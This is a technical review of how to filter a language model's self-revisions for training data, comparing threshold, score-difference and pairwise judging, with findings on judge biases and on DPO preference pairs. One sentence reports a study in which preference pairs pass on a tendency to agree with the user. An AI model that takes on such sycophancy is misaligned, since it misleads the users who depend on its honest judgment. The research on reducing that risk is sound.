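A developer who finds large differences between prompt types can set a threshold for each type. Another option is the quantile threshold described earlier, which keeps a top fraction of each batch.

| | Global threshold | Threshold per category | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for calibration | One sample | One sample per category | None needed to set it |
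| Every score rises by one point | More revisions pass | More revisions pass | The same revisions pass |
| The revisions get better | More pass | More pass | The same share passes |
| Coding prompts score low | Few coding revisions pass | Coding has its own threshold | Few pass, unless coding has its own percentile |

Setting a separate threshold for each category suits Ye and Ng's ratings, where a global threshold of 7 would favour academic prompts over coding ones. Category thresholds don't correct for differences between prompts in the same category, and each category needs enough labels to set one. A percentile threshold is reasonable for a reward model whose scale has no known meaning, but it keeps the same share of revisions from a terrible batch as from an excellent one.

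Some papers report a fixed threshold and relate it to a percentile. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.13 in a pipeline that revises prompts instead of answers. A model writes two answers to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scores them. If either answer scores below 0.13, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt and the model answers again, up to three times. The pipeline then adds the prompt and its answers to the training data, even if an answer still scores below 0.13.

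A score of 0.13 has no meaning outside that reward model, and the percentile doesn't clarify it. Lee and colleagues write that 0.13 corresponds to about the top 30% of the initial scores, but elsewhere that it leads to revising about 30% of the prompts. These can't both be true, because if only 30% of the answers score above 0.13, at least 70% of the prompts must have an answer below it.

Lee and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15 and trained models on the resulting data. With DPO, a threshold of around 0.13 worked best, and higher values also worked well. With SimPO, another method that trains on preference pairs, performance declined at the higher thresholds. The best threshold therefore depended on the training method as well as on the judge. They also asked people to check 30 of the decisions about whether to revise a prompt, and the majority agreed with the reward model on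 23. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 59% to 88%.

They also trained a model on the original data filtered by reward, without revising the prompts. It did worse on all six reported measures than a model trained on the unfiltered data. Discarding prompts that score badly may hurt the model more than keeping the bad answers would, so a developer should test a threshold by training on the data as well as by checking labels.

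### When many revisions get the same score

Calibration may call for a threshold that the judge's scores are too clustered to support. Sood reanalysed 480 chatbot answers with scores from GPT-4.1-nano, the judge, and labels from GPT-5, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of the answers and 0.85 or more to 86.3%, but only 47.9% of GPT-5's labels were 0.85 or more.

With τ = 0.85, 86.3% of these answers pass, and at least 44% of those that pass have labels below 0.85. Raising τ slightly cuts the pass rate to 25.3% and rejects at least 47% of the answers whose labels reach 0.85. The developer can't choose a pass rate in between, because the judge gives every answer in the clump the same score. If a tiny change to the judge moved its most common score from 0.85 to 0.84, a threshold of 0.85 would also reject most of the dataset.

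A finer scale may not separate revisions that receive the same score. GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 possible scores in Landesberg's test. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, expanding the scale from 9 to 99 points lowered the share of pairs with equal prompted grades from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. Expected grades separate tied revisions using the probabilities the judge already assigns to each grade. If those probabilities aren't available, the pipeline can run a second test, such as a comparison with the original, on only the tied revisions.

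### The order of the rubric

A judge that grades one answer at a time can still favour a score because of its position in the rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six judges a five-point rubric in ten different orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

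If the rubric runs from 1 to 5, a judge that favours the last position will probably give too many high scores, and reversing the list will produce too many low ones. The same revision can then pass under one layout and fail under the other. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest on a three- or five-point scale and stronger on two- and nine-point scales. The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for scores on several, such as coherence and relevance.

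Xu and colleagues found that changing the order of the rubric changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these were probably near-ties, but a constant shift can't change the ranking, so the order must have affected some scores more than others. If it had shifted every score by the same amount, the score-difference rule would have cancelled the effect and calibration would have absorbed it.

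Averaging the scores from several random orders reduces the bias. Among the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. The averages also take fractional values, which helps break up clumps in the scores. But three orders triple the number of judge calls, so the threshold rule no longer needs fewer calls than swapped judging. For a judge with little bias, keeping one order and calibrating the threshold with it takes fewer calls, though the threshold needs recalibrating if anyone edits the rubric.

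## Which kind of judging picks the better version more often

In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, judging two answers together identified the better one far more often than scoring each separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of tone could sway joint judgments much more easily than separate scores. These results can both be true because most of Landesberg's pairs differed in quality, while Tripathi and colleagues changed an answer's style and kept its content the same. A self-revision can change quality, style or both.

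### Differences that separate scores miss

Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways and checked its choices against reference labels. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 when judging them separately and could declare a tie when reading them together.

| | Separate scoring | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when the judge picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
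| Correct overall, with a tie counting as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain recovered | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In the last row, 0% means no better than random choice and 100% means always picking the answer with the higher label. Mistakes on pairs with a large quality gap lower the percentage more.

About four-fifths of the improvement in overall accuracy, calculated from the published figures, came from pairs that separate scoring had tied. In 3,662 of those pairs the labels favoured one answer, and joint reading was right on 78.5% of them. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. So GPT-5 could often tell apart two answers it had given the same score. The rest of the improvement came from pairs where separate scoring had picked a winner. Joint reading was right on about 84% of those, compared with 75% for separate scoring.

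The low tie rate is less informative than the accuracy, because the prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable. Landesberg doesn't mention judging each pair in both orders, so order bias may have lowered joint reading's accuracy.

The totals include 500 easy control pairs, each matching an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one. GPT-5 got nearly all of these right, which inflates the results for both methods. Without them, overall accuracy would be roughly 79% for joint reading and 57% for separate scoring. The controls could inflate the recovered gain even more, because their quality gaps are large. But if separate scoring did no worse than chance on the other pairs, the controls account for at most 21.1% of the possible gain, the share that separate scoring recovered across all pairs. Joint reading must then have recovered at least 51% of the possible gain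 on the other pairs.

The source of the labels is a bigger uncertainty. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used Chatbot Arena prompts with the same set of answer sources, and its labels were scores that GPT-5 gave to each answer separately. The labels in the later test probably have the same origin. If so, the test measures how well GPT-5's choices match GPT-5's grades, not how well they match people's preferences. That should have helped separate scoring if it helped either method, so joint reading's lead is still notable.

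Joint reading no longer beat separate scoring when the judge had to find the best of four answers. On 100 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate scoring recovered 26.2% of the possible gain and joint reading recovered 12.3%. On 40 prompts with GPT-5, separate scoring recovered 79.8% and joint reading 68.6%. Joint reading compared every pair of answers, so it took six calls per prompt instead of four, and it used more than twice as many tokens.

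A larger best-of-four analysis favoured joint reading by 51.3% to 20.7%, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons. The stricter audit's 79.8% for GPT-5's separate scores may not be typical, because those scores recovered only 21.0% in Landesberg's main test of 5,000 prompts. A filter chooses between two versions, so the matched pairs are the closer comparison. The audit is still a reason not to assume that joint reading always does better.

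### When only the tone changes

Tripathi and colleagues used four open models as judges, two small and two large, all released in 2024. In their first test, each judge chose between two existing answers to a prompt from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more flattering, or longer and more complex. The researchers told it to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. The rewrite resembles an empty revision, which changes the wording without improving the answer.

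The second test used prompts with three formatting requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. A program confirmed that the answers met all three. The judges had to consider only the formatting, so a tie was the correct verdict.

| Judge | Flips, joint reading | Flips, separate scoring | Ties at equal quality, joint reading | Ties at equal quality, separate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
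| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

All three kinds of rewriting had about the same effect, with average flip rates near 35% for joint reading and 9% for separate scoring. Larger judges didn't consistently have lower flip rates. Order bias is an unlikely cause, because the researchers showed every pair in both orders and combined the probabilities.

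A flip may be correct, because an assertive rewrite may be clearer than the original. This test measured changes of verdict, not agreement with people. Some verdicts would probably change after any rewording, so a rewrite in the same tone would be a useful baseline. In the formatting test, mistakes can be identified because the correct verdict is a tie. The joint judges still picked a winner in more than 92% of the pairs, even though their instructions offered a tie as an ordinary option.

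### Robust to tone, or insensitive to quality

Separate scoring produced fewer flips, but that doesn't establish that the judge ignores tone. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would produce no flips, and rounding removes small differences whatever their cause. Suppose a judge would rate an original at 7.1 and its revision at 7.4 if it could use decimals, but has to give both a 7. The tie misses a real improvement if the extra 0.3 came from correcting a detail, but it is the right result if the 0.3 came from sounding more confident.

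Another test by Tripathi and colleagues suggests that some of separate scoring's robustness is real. They paired an answer that met all three formatting requirements with one that broke one, two or three of them, then rewrote the worse answer to sound more assertive. Before the rewrite, the two large models could identify the better answer with either method, especially when the other answer broke several requirements. Afterwards, joint reading became much less accurate, most of all when the worse answer broke only one or two requirements. Separate scoring stayed about as accurate, so its scores respond to clear defects and aren't just stuck at one value.

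Landesberg's tied pairs are evidence that the scores missed real differences, since GPT-5 could distinguish the answers in most of these pairs when it read them together. A small pilot in the same paper is closer to self-revision because one model wrote all the answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored four answers to each of 24 prompts. It gave both answers the same score in 69.4% of the pairs, and choosing by score recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain.

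Separate scoring therefore seems robust when a defect is large enough to change the score, but insensitive to smaller differences. How small a difference it can detect depends on the scale. Tripathi and colleagues used a seven-point scale and describe using expected grades, but their high tie rates presumably come from whole-number scores. Expected grades might have produced fewer ties and more flips.

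### Why both results can hold

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) contradicts two predictions of the simplest reconciliation, which is that joint reading detects real differences that coarse scores hide but also produces a winner when quality is equal. If that were the whole explanation, finer scores would remove joint reading's advantage on ordinary pairs, and joint reading would do badly only when the two answers were about equally good.

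They tested the same judges with both methods on three sets of answer pairs whose preferred answer is known. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers. RewardBench-Chat also contains mostly straightforward pairs, and its labels allow no ties. In LLMBar-Adversarial, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table lists accuracy for separate scoring first, then for joint reading.

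| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench-Chat | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.5% / 60.7% | 75.7% / 88.0% | 52.4% / 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 96.1% | 78.1% / 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% / 67.9% | 88.5% / 95.8% | 82.8% / 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% / 69.4% | 90.2% / 93.9% | 87.8% / 85.9% |

On MT-Bench, the separate scores were whole numbers, so ties could explain part of joint reading's lead. On RewardBench-Chat, Jeong and colleagues used expected grades, which rarely tie, and joint reading still led by 3.6 to 12.3 points. Seeing both answers therefore seems to do more for the judge than prevent ties, perhaps because the judge can notice in one answer what the other left out.

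A simulation by Landesberg also suggests that coarse scores are only part of the explanation. With the same amount of noise, switching from continuous scores to 20 levels reduced the recovered gain from 57.6% to 54.9%. In the real data, GPT-5 used about 20 different scores but recovered only 21.0%. The number of levels alone can't explain this low figure, although the loss could be larger if most answers fall into a few of those levels.

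The LLMBar-Adversarial results contradict the second prediction. One answer in each pair is clearly better at following the instruction, yet all four judges did worse when they read the answers together than when they scored them separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.1% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive answers were misleading it.

One of these prompts asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the other lists uses in medicine, finance and several other fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo read both answers, it preferred the list for its breadth, although the prompt had asked for only one example. A model revising its own answer can easily replace a single example with a list in an attempt to make the answer more complete.

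Jeong and colleagues also had a joint judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts they examined, the judge's explanation correctly identified what was wrong with the answer it chose, but the judge gave that flaw too little weight.

A better explanation is that joint reading makes the judge more sensitive to any visible difference, in quality or polish. This helps unless the worse answer looks better, in which case it hurts. Joint reading therefore suits plain corrections. It is riskiest for revisions that sound more confident or thorough but have dropped a fact or stopped following the instruction.

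The task may matter too. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers to software engineering tasks and found joint comparisons neither accurate nor consistent. Judges often changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The best separate scores correlated with human scores at 0.81 for translating code and 0.69 for generating it. But those correlations include the prompt effect, so they don't show how often separate scoring would pick the better of two versions.

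### Stronger and newer judges

The gap between the two methods narrows with stronger judges. On the misleading pairs in LLMBar-Adversarial, separate scoring led by 16.3 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but by 1.9 with GPT-4o, a difference of six pairs out of 319. Joint reading's lead on RewardBench-Chat also shrank, from 12.3 points to 3.6. These models are several generations old.

Among newer judges, GPT-5.2 hid fewer differences by giving tied scores. In a 500-prompt test by Landesberg, it scored 24.8% of pairs equally, compared with 55% to 61% for the other four judges. Choosing by its separate scores recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. If the labels do come from GPT-5, a closely related model, that figure may overstate GPT-5.2's performance, but its lower tie rate doesn't depend on the labels.

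Newer models can still favour polish when they compare two answers, as GPT-5.5 did with citations in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. A mild warning helped in those tests, but it may not work as well against a confident tone, which is harder to describe and can be part of a good answer. A developer could test this by having a model make a sample of originals more assertive without changing their content, then counting how many of the rewrites the judge accepts as improvements.

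### What the results mean for a fixed threshold

Landesberg, Tripathi and Jeong all turned separate scores into a preference by picking the higher-scoring answer. They therefore compared the pairwise rule with something close to the score-difference rule, and none of them tested a fixed threshold.

The 9% flip rate doesn't show how often a more assertive tone would move an answer past a fixed threshold, because a flip also depends on the other answer's score. Suppose the tone raises an answer from 6 to 7. It now passes a threshold of 7, but the preference doesn't flip if the competing answer scored 8. If the competing answer scored 6, the preference may flip even though neither answer would pass a threshold of 8.

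Two answers with the same score fall on the same side of every threshold. In the formatting test, 84.6% to 93.2% of the pairs had the same score, depending on the judge, so a threshold could have separated at most about 7% to 15% of them. If self-revisions behave like these pairs, a change of tone will seldom get a bad answer past the threshold, but an empty revision will nearly always pass if the original would have passed. The score-difference rule would reject most of these empty revisions.

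### Examining each version before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues propose a method called PRePair, in which the judge writes an analysis of each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other answer. In a third call, it sees both answers and both analyses and picks a winner.

This raised accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 gained 3.1 points and GPT-4o gained 0.3. To check whether the written analyses alone explained the gains, the researchers had the judges write them in the same format with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reached 37.6% and GPT-4o-mini 68.7%, so most of the benefit for these two came from reading the answers separately.

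The method can slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1% and GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3%, while the other two judges did slightly better. It also takes three calls instead of one. After the first round, a refinement loop can reuse its analysis of the current answer, so each new revision needs only two calls, one for analysis and one for comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested a two-step procedure that follows a similar idea.

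A pipeline could instead score each version separately and compare them side by side only if the scores tie. In Landesberg's matched pairs, this would have been right about 77% of the time and used an average of 2.6 calls per pair, compared with 81% and one call for side-by-side comparison alone. The extra calls make more sense when revisions tend to add polish, because a clear difference in the separate scores then decides the choice before the judge sees both versions together.

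For tied revisions, comparing is worthwhile if it gives better results than always keeping the original. Suppose the comparison is right 78.5% of the time, as in Landesberg's tied pairs, and that good and bad revisions change quality by equal amounts. Comparing then raises average quality unless bad revisions outnumber good ones by more than 3.7 to 1. A bias towards polished revisions lowers that limit. If the judge accepts 90% of good revisions but also 50% of bad ones, comparing raises average quality only when there are fewer than 1.8 bad revisions for every good one.

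Scoring each answer several times can break ties without having the judge read the answers together. Landesberg had a judge score each of four answers five times and averaged the results. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A simulated version that rescored only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

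## What each rule lets into the training data

The pairwise and threshold rules would put different revisions into the training set even if the judge never made a mistake. The pairwise rule would admit a revision that improves on a poor original but is still below the threshold. The threshold rule would reject that revision, but it would admit a good one that is no better than its original.

### The four cases

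| | Reaches the fixed score | Falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the original | Every rule keeps it | The pairwise and score-difference rules keep it |
| Doesn't beat the original | Only the threshold rule keeps it | No rule keeps it |

The rules give different results for two kinds of revision. One is a revision that improves on the original but is still poor. Suppose a user asks for the median of 4, 9, 1 and 7, and the original answer is 9, the largest number. The revision uses a better method, sorting the numbers into 1, 4, 7, 9, but it then wrongly answers 4 instead of averaging the two middle numbers to get 5.5.

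A fixed quality score can let in a good revision that is worse than its original. For example, a user asks whether cooked rice can be frozen, and the model first tells them to cool it within an hour, freeze it in an airtight container and reheat it until it is steaming hot. The revision gives the same advice but leaves out the reheating. Most judges would give the revision a decent score, but a judge that read both answers should prefer the original.

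How often the rules disagree depends on the data. The earlier illustration of prompt effects used Landesberg's split of the variance, a threshold at the average score, and revisions no better than their originals on average. Under those assumptions, the pairwise and threshold rules disagree on about 38% of revisions, with about 19% in each of the two disputed cases.

### Six prompts

In this invented example, a perfect judge knows the true quality of every answer, and the threshold is 7.

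| Prompt | Original | Revision | Pairwise | Threshold | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | keeps | rejects | rejects |
| B | 8 | 7.5 | rejects | keeps | rejects |
| C | 6 | 8 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| D | 5 | 4 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| E | 9 | 9 | rejects | keeps | rejects |
| F | 4 | 6 | keeps | rejects | rejects |

The pairwise and threshold rules each keep three revisions but have only one in common.

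| | Pairwise | Threshold | Combined | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions kept | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean quality of the kept revisions | 6.33 | 8.17 | 8 | 6.58 |
| Mean gain over their originals | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Mean of all six answers if originals replace rejected revisions | 6.83 | 6.08 | 6.17 | 6.58 |

If the pipeline drops the prompts whose revisions it rejects, the threshold rule produces the dataset with the higher mean score, 8.17. If the pipeline uses the originals for those prompts instead, the pairwise rule produces the higher mean. It raises the mean from 5.83 for the six originals to 6.83, the most any filter could achieve here, because it picks the better version for every prompt. The threshold rule raises the mean only to 6.08.

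That is worse than using every revision without a filter. The threshold rule keeps out one bad revision, D, but it also rejects the improvements to A and F and restores originals that score 3 and 4. A lower threshold would do better with this fallback. At τ = 5, the rule accepts A and F, still rejects D, and raises the mean to 6.75. A threshold chosen for a pipeline that drops prompts can therefore be much too high for one that falls back on originals.

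### Easy prompts and weak originals

The two rules also select different prompts. In the example, the original answers averaged 7.67 for prompts kept by the threshold rule and 4.33 for those kept by the pairwise rule. Six prompts are too few to distinguish hard prompts from unlucky first answers, but the variance model used for the four cases can separate them. Its figures are in standard deviations of the scores, with 0 as the dataset's average.

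| Rule | Share of revisions kept | Average prompt effect | Average score of the original | Average score of the revision | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 50% | 0 | −0.29 | +0.29 | 0.58 |
| Threshold | 50% | +0.59 | +0.59 | +0.80 | 0.21 |
| Combined | 31% | +0.48 | +0.24 | +0.88 | 0.63 |

The threshold rule shifts the dataset strongly towards easy prompts. The pairwise rule leaves the mix of easy and hard prompts unchanged in this model, but favours revisions of originals that were weak for their prompt. In real pipelines it may also favour hard prompts, because a model has more room to improve a poor answer than an excellent one. *FINEST* (2026), which tested ways of improving answers about sensitive topics, found one case in which the originals beat the revisions.

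The best evidence on easy prompts comes from mathematics, where developers often sample several solutions to each problem and discard those with the wrong final answer. Like the threshold rule, this applies a fixed test to each answer, but to fresh samples instead of revisions. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used dataset built this way from MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions kept, and 51.1% of its problems had no solutions left after filtering.

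The filter checked answers against a key, so a miscalibrated judge can't explain the loss of hard prompts, which happens because hard problems produce fewer correct solutions. Better calibration would keep a judge from removing more hard prompts than it should, but a threshold would still remove some.

Tong and colleagues then built two datasets that corrected the imbalance. For the first, a model sampled solutions to each problem until 40 were correct. For the second, it collected more solutions for harder problems. They compared both with a dataset of similar size, about 590,000 examples, made by sampling every problem equally often.

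| Model trained | Equal sampling | Equal number of correct solutions | More solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

These are average accuracies on six mathematics tests. The smaller general models gained most, and Llama3-8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 39.7% to 46.6% with the third dataset. The two stronger models gained about one percentage point, perhaps because they had little left to learn from these problems. The third dataset slightly lowered every model's accuracy on GSM8K, which has easier school problems.

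A small correction may not be enough, since accuracy on MATH hardly improved when Tong and colleagues sampled all problems equally but made sure that every hard problem had at least one correct solution. For easy problems, guaranteeing one solution each was enough to raise accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points when the dataset was small and weighted towards hard problems. A revision pipeline could likewise keep a few revisions for each easy prompt and use its remaining calls on the hard ones.

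Extra attempts at hard prompts are riskier when a judge filters the revisions. Suppose the judge passes 80% of good revisions and 10% of bad ones. On an easy prompt, where 70% of revisions are good, 95% of those that pass are good. On a hard prompt, where only 5% are good, that share falls to 30%. If the pipeline keeps revising until the hard prompt has its quota of accepted answers, most of them will be bad. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem, at least for final answers, because they had an answer key.

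The pairwise rule, by contrast, can let in a poor revision because the original was even worse. Some originals are weak because the prompt is vague or badly written. In tests reported in *Instruction Quality Matters*, higher-quality prompts improved both the best and the worst answers that a model sampled. Before training on revisions of answers to bad prompts, it makes sense to check whether the prompts need rewriting.

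Shifts in the data can also build up when a model repeatedly generates answers, filters them, and trains on the ones it keeps. Song and colleagues ran this cycle on school mathematics. After several rounds, a small model was more likely than before to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, which means its answers had become less varied. They suggest that the model couldn't recognize rare correct answers and so filtered them out.

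### Copying a revision

Supervised fine-tuning does not use the original answer, so the quality of the kept revision matters more than how much it improved on the original. This seems at first to favour the threshold rule, whose kept answers have a mean score of 8.17.

An answer can teach a model something only if it is better than what the model would have written. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers from weaker models, and its average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. Fine-tuning it on its own answers also lowered the average, to 62.7. In a third test, they fine-tuned another 8B model on answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. It improved only when the answers came from a model stronger than itself, and the gain grew with that model's strength.

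By this standard, the threshold rule's dataset is less useful than you would expect from its average quality. Prompt E's revision scores 9, but the model's original answer is already that good, so training on the revision is much like training on the model's own output. Prompt A's revision scores only 5 but is better than the model's current answer. The mean gains of 2 and 0.5 may therefore be a better guide than the mean qualities to what the two datasets teach.

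Training on poor revisions can still harm the model. The revision about the median would teach the model to sort the numbers, which is right, and to pick the lower of the two middle ones, which is wrong. The model might then make that mistake on problems it used to solve. Unlike the pairwise rule, the threshold rule keeps such answers out.

Higher-quality data isn't always better for fine-tuning. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained a model in two stages, first on revisions of its own answers and then on revisions of a stronger model's answers. They report that raising data quality step by step worked better than starting with the high-quality data.

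### Learning from a difference

What a model learns from a preference pair depends on how the two answers differ. Geng and colleagues propose that training on a pair can improve a model even when both answers are worse than the model's own, as long as the preferred answer is better than the rejected one. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is the quality gap between the two answers.

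Their first experiment used weaker models' answers, which had made Llama-3.1-8B worse when it was fine-tuned on them. When the researchers paired each answer with an even worse one and trained with DPO, the average rose from 63.9 to 64.5. Both runs used the same better answers, so the gain came from the contrast with the worse ones.

A second experiment used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings on average before training.

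| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the answers it was trained to copy, even though that meant using fewer headings. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and far beyond either one. When trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

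A model's revisions may differ from its originals in some consistent but unimportant way, such as an extra caution at the end. Training on pairs of originals and revisions can then teach the model to add cautions everywhere. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar side effect, in which preference pairs on neutral topics pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

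The experiment closest to self-revision paired Llama-3.1-8B's own answers with those of a smaller model. Training it to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered the score to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected direction. The pairs that favor the smaller model's answers resemble those a threshold rule creates when it keeps a revision worse than its original.

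#### The 21 datasets

Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap needs to be using seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of models, always labeling the larger model's answers as preferred. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between the two models' average ratings. The researchers then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, on each dataset.

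Performance on 11 benchmarks rose as the gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. In one of the successful datasets, the preferred answers came from a 3B model and the rejected ones from a 1.5B model. Training on it raised the average from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model scored only 57.5. Training on the Tülu 3 project's own preference data, in which GPT-4o chose among answers from much stronger models, raised the average to 63.0.

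There were two exceptions. Pairs whose better answers came from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the model in training, helped less than expected from the gap between the two answers. The preferred answer therefore has to meet a minimum quality, though a low one. Training made the model worse when the pairs ranked the 72B model's answers above those of the 14B or 32B model. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the trained model's own, and training lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that this discouraged good behaviour.

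*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another exception. Qwen3-8B scored 1.3 points lower on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, after training on pairs that ranked the answers of a weaker 7B search model above those of its 3B version.

Self-revision may not produce a large enough score gap between an original and its revision. A gap of 0.55 is about 14% of a scale from 1 to 5, but in Ye and Ng's results, revising every answer raised the average score by only 0.16 out of ten, or less than 2% of the scale. The judges and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but unfiltered revisions probably differ too little from their originals to make good pairs. In the variance model, the average gap is 0.58 standard deviations under the pairwise rule and 0.21 under the threshold rule, which also labels the worse answer as the better one in 38% of its pairs.

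Some pairs can be labelled the wrong way round, as long as the direction is right on average. When GPT-4o relabelled Geng and colleagues' most successful dataset, its labels matched the originals on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on the GPT-4o labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

#### Reasoning problems

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on mathematical reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*. Fine-tuning an 8B model on a weaker model's solutions made it worse. Training it with DPO to prefer those solutions to an even weaker model's improved it about as much as training it on pairs of right and wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

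They then kept the weakest model's solutions as the rejected answers and took the preferred answers from increasingly strong models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, while science and programming scores rose. They attribute the gains to the wider gap between preferred and rejected answers. But the preferred answers were also getting better, so the experiment can't show whether the gains came from the gap or from the better answers.

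The result of another of their tests is harder to explain. They sampled solutions from a single model, as a self-revision pipeline would, and made four kinds of pair from the same 3,500 problems. Before training, the 8B model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised this to 73.0%, the best result. The other three kinds of pair also helped, including the kind that trained it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones, and the lowest score after training was 71.9%.

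Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the final answer is correct. This is possible, since a solution can contain good reasoning and still end in a wrong answer. But a gain from reversed pairs could also mean that part of the benefit of DPO doesn't depend on the labels. In either case, keeping only revisions that correct the final answer would discard pairs the model could still learn from.

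In one study, researchers rated every solution on qualities such as whether each step follows from the last, then kept the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference on a given quality. Models trained on these smaller sets could match or beat one trained on all 16,500 pairs. This supports requiring a revision to beat the original by a margin before it goes into a preference pair.

### How much the better answer's quality matters

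In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answer and much less on the gap between it and the rejected one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Geng and colleagues used, so the starting point doesn't explain the disagreement.

In one experiment, a reward model ranked five answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. When the rejected answer was always the worst, changing the preferred answer from the second-worst to the best raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred answer was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected. Further tests more carefully separated the effect of answer quality from the effect of the quality gap between the two answers.

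| Change | Average score of preferred answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better preferred answers, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better preferred answers, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Larger gap, same preferred answers | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Larger gap, same preferred answers | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

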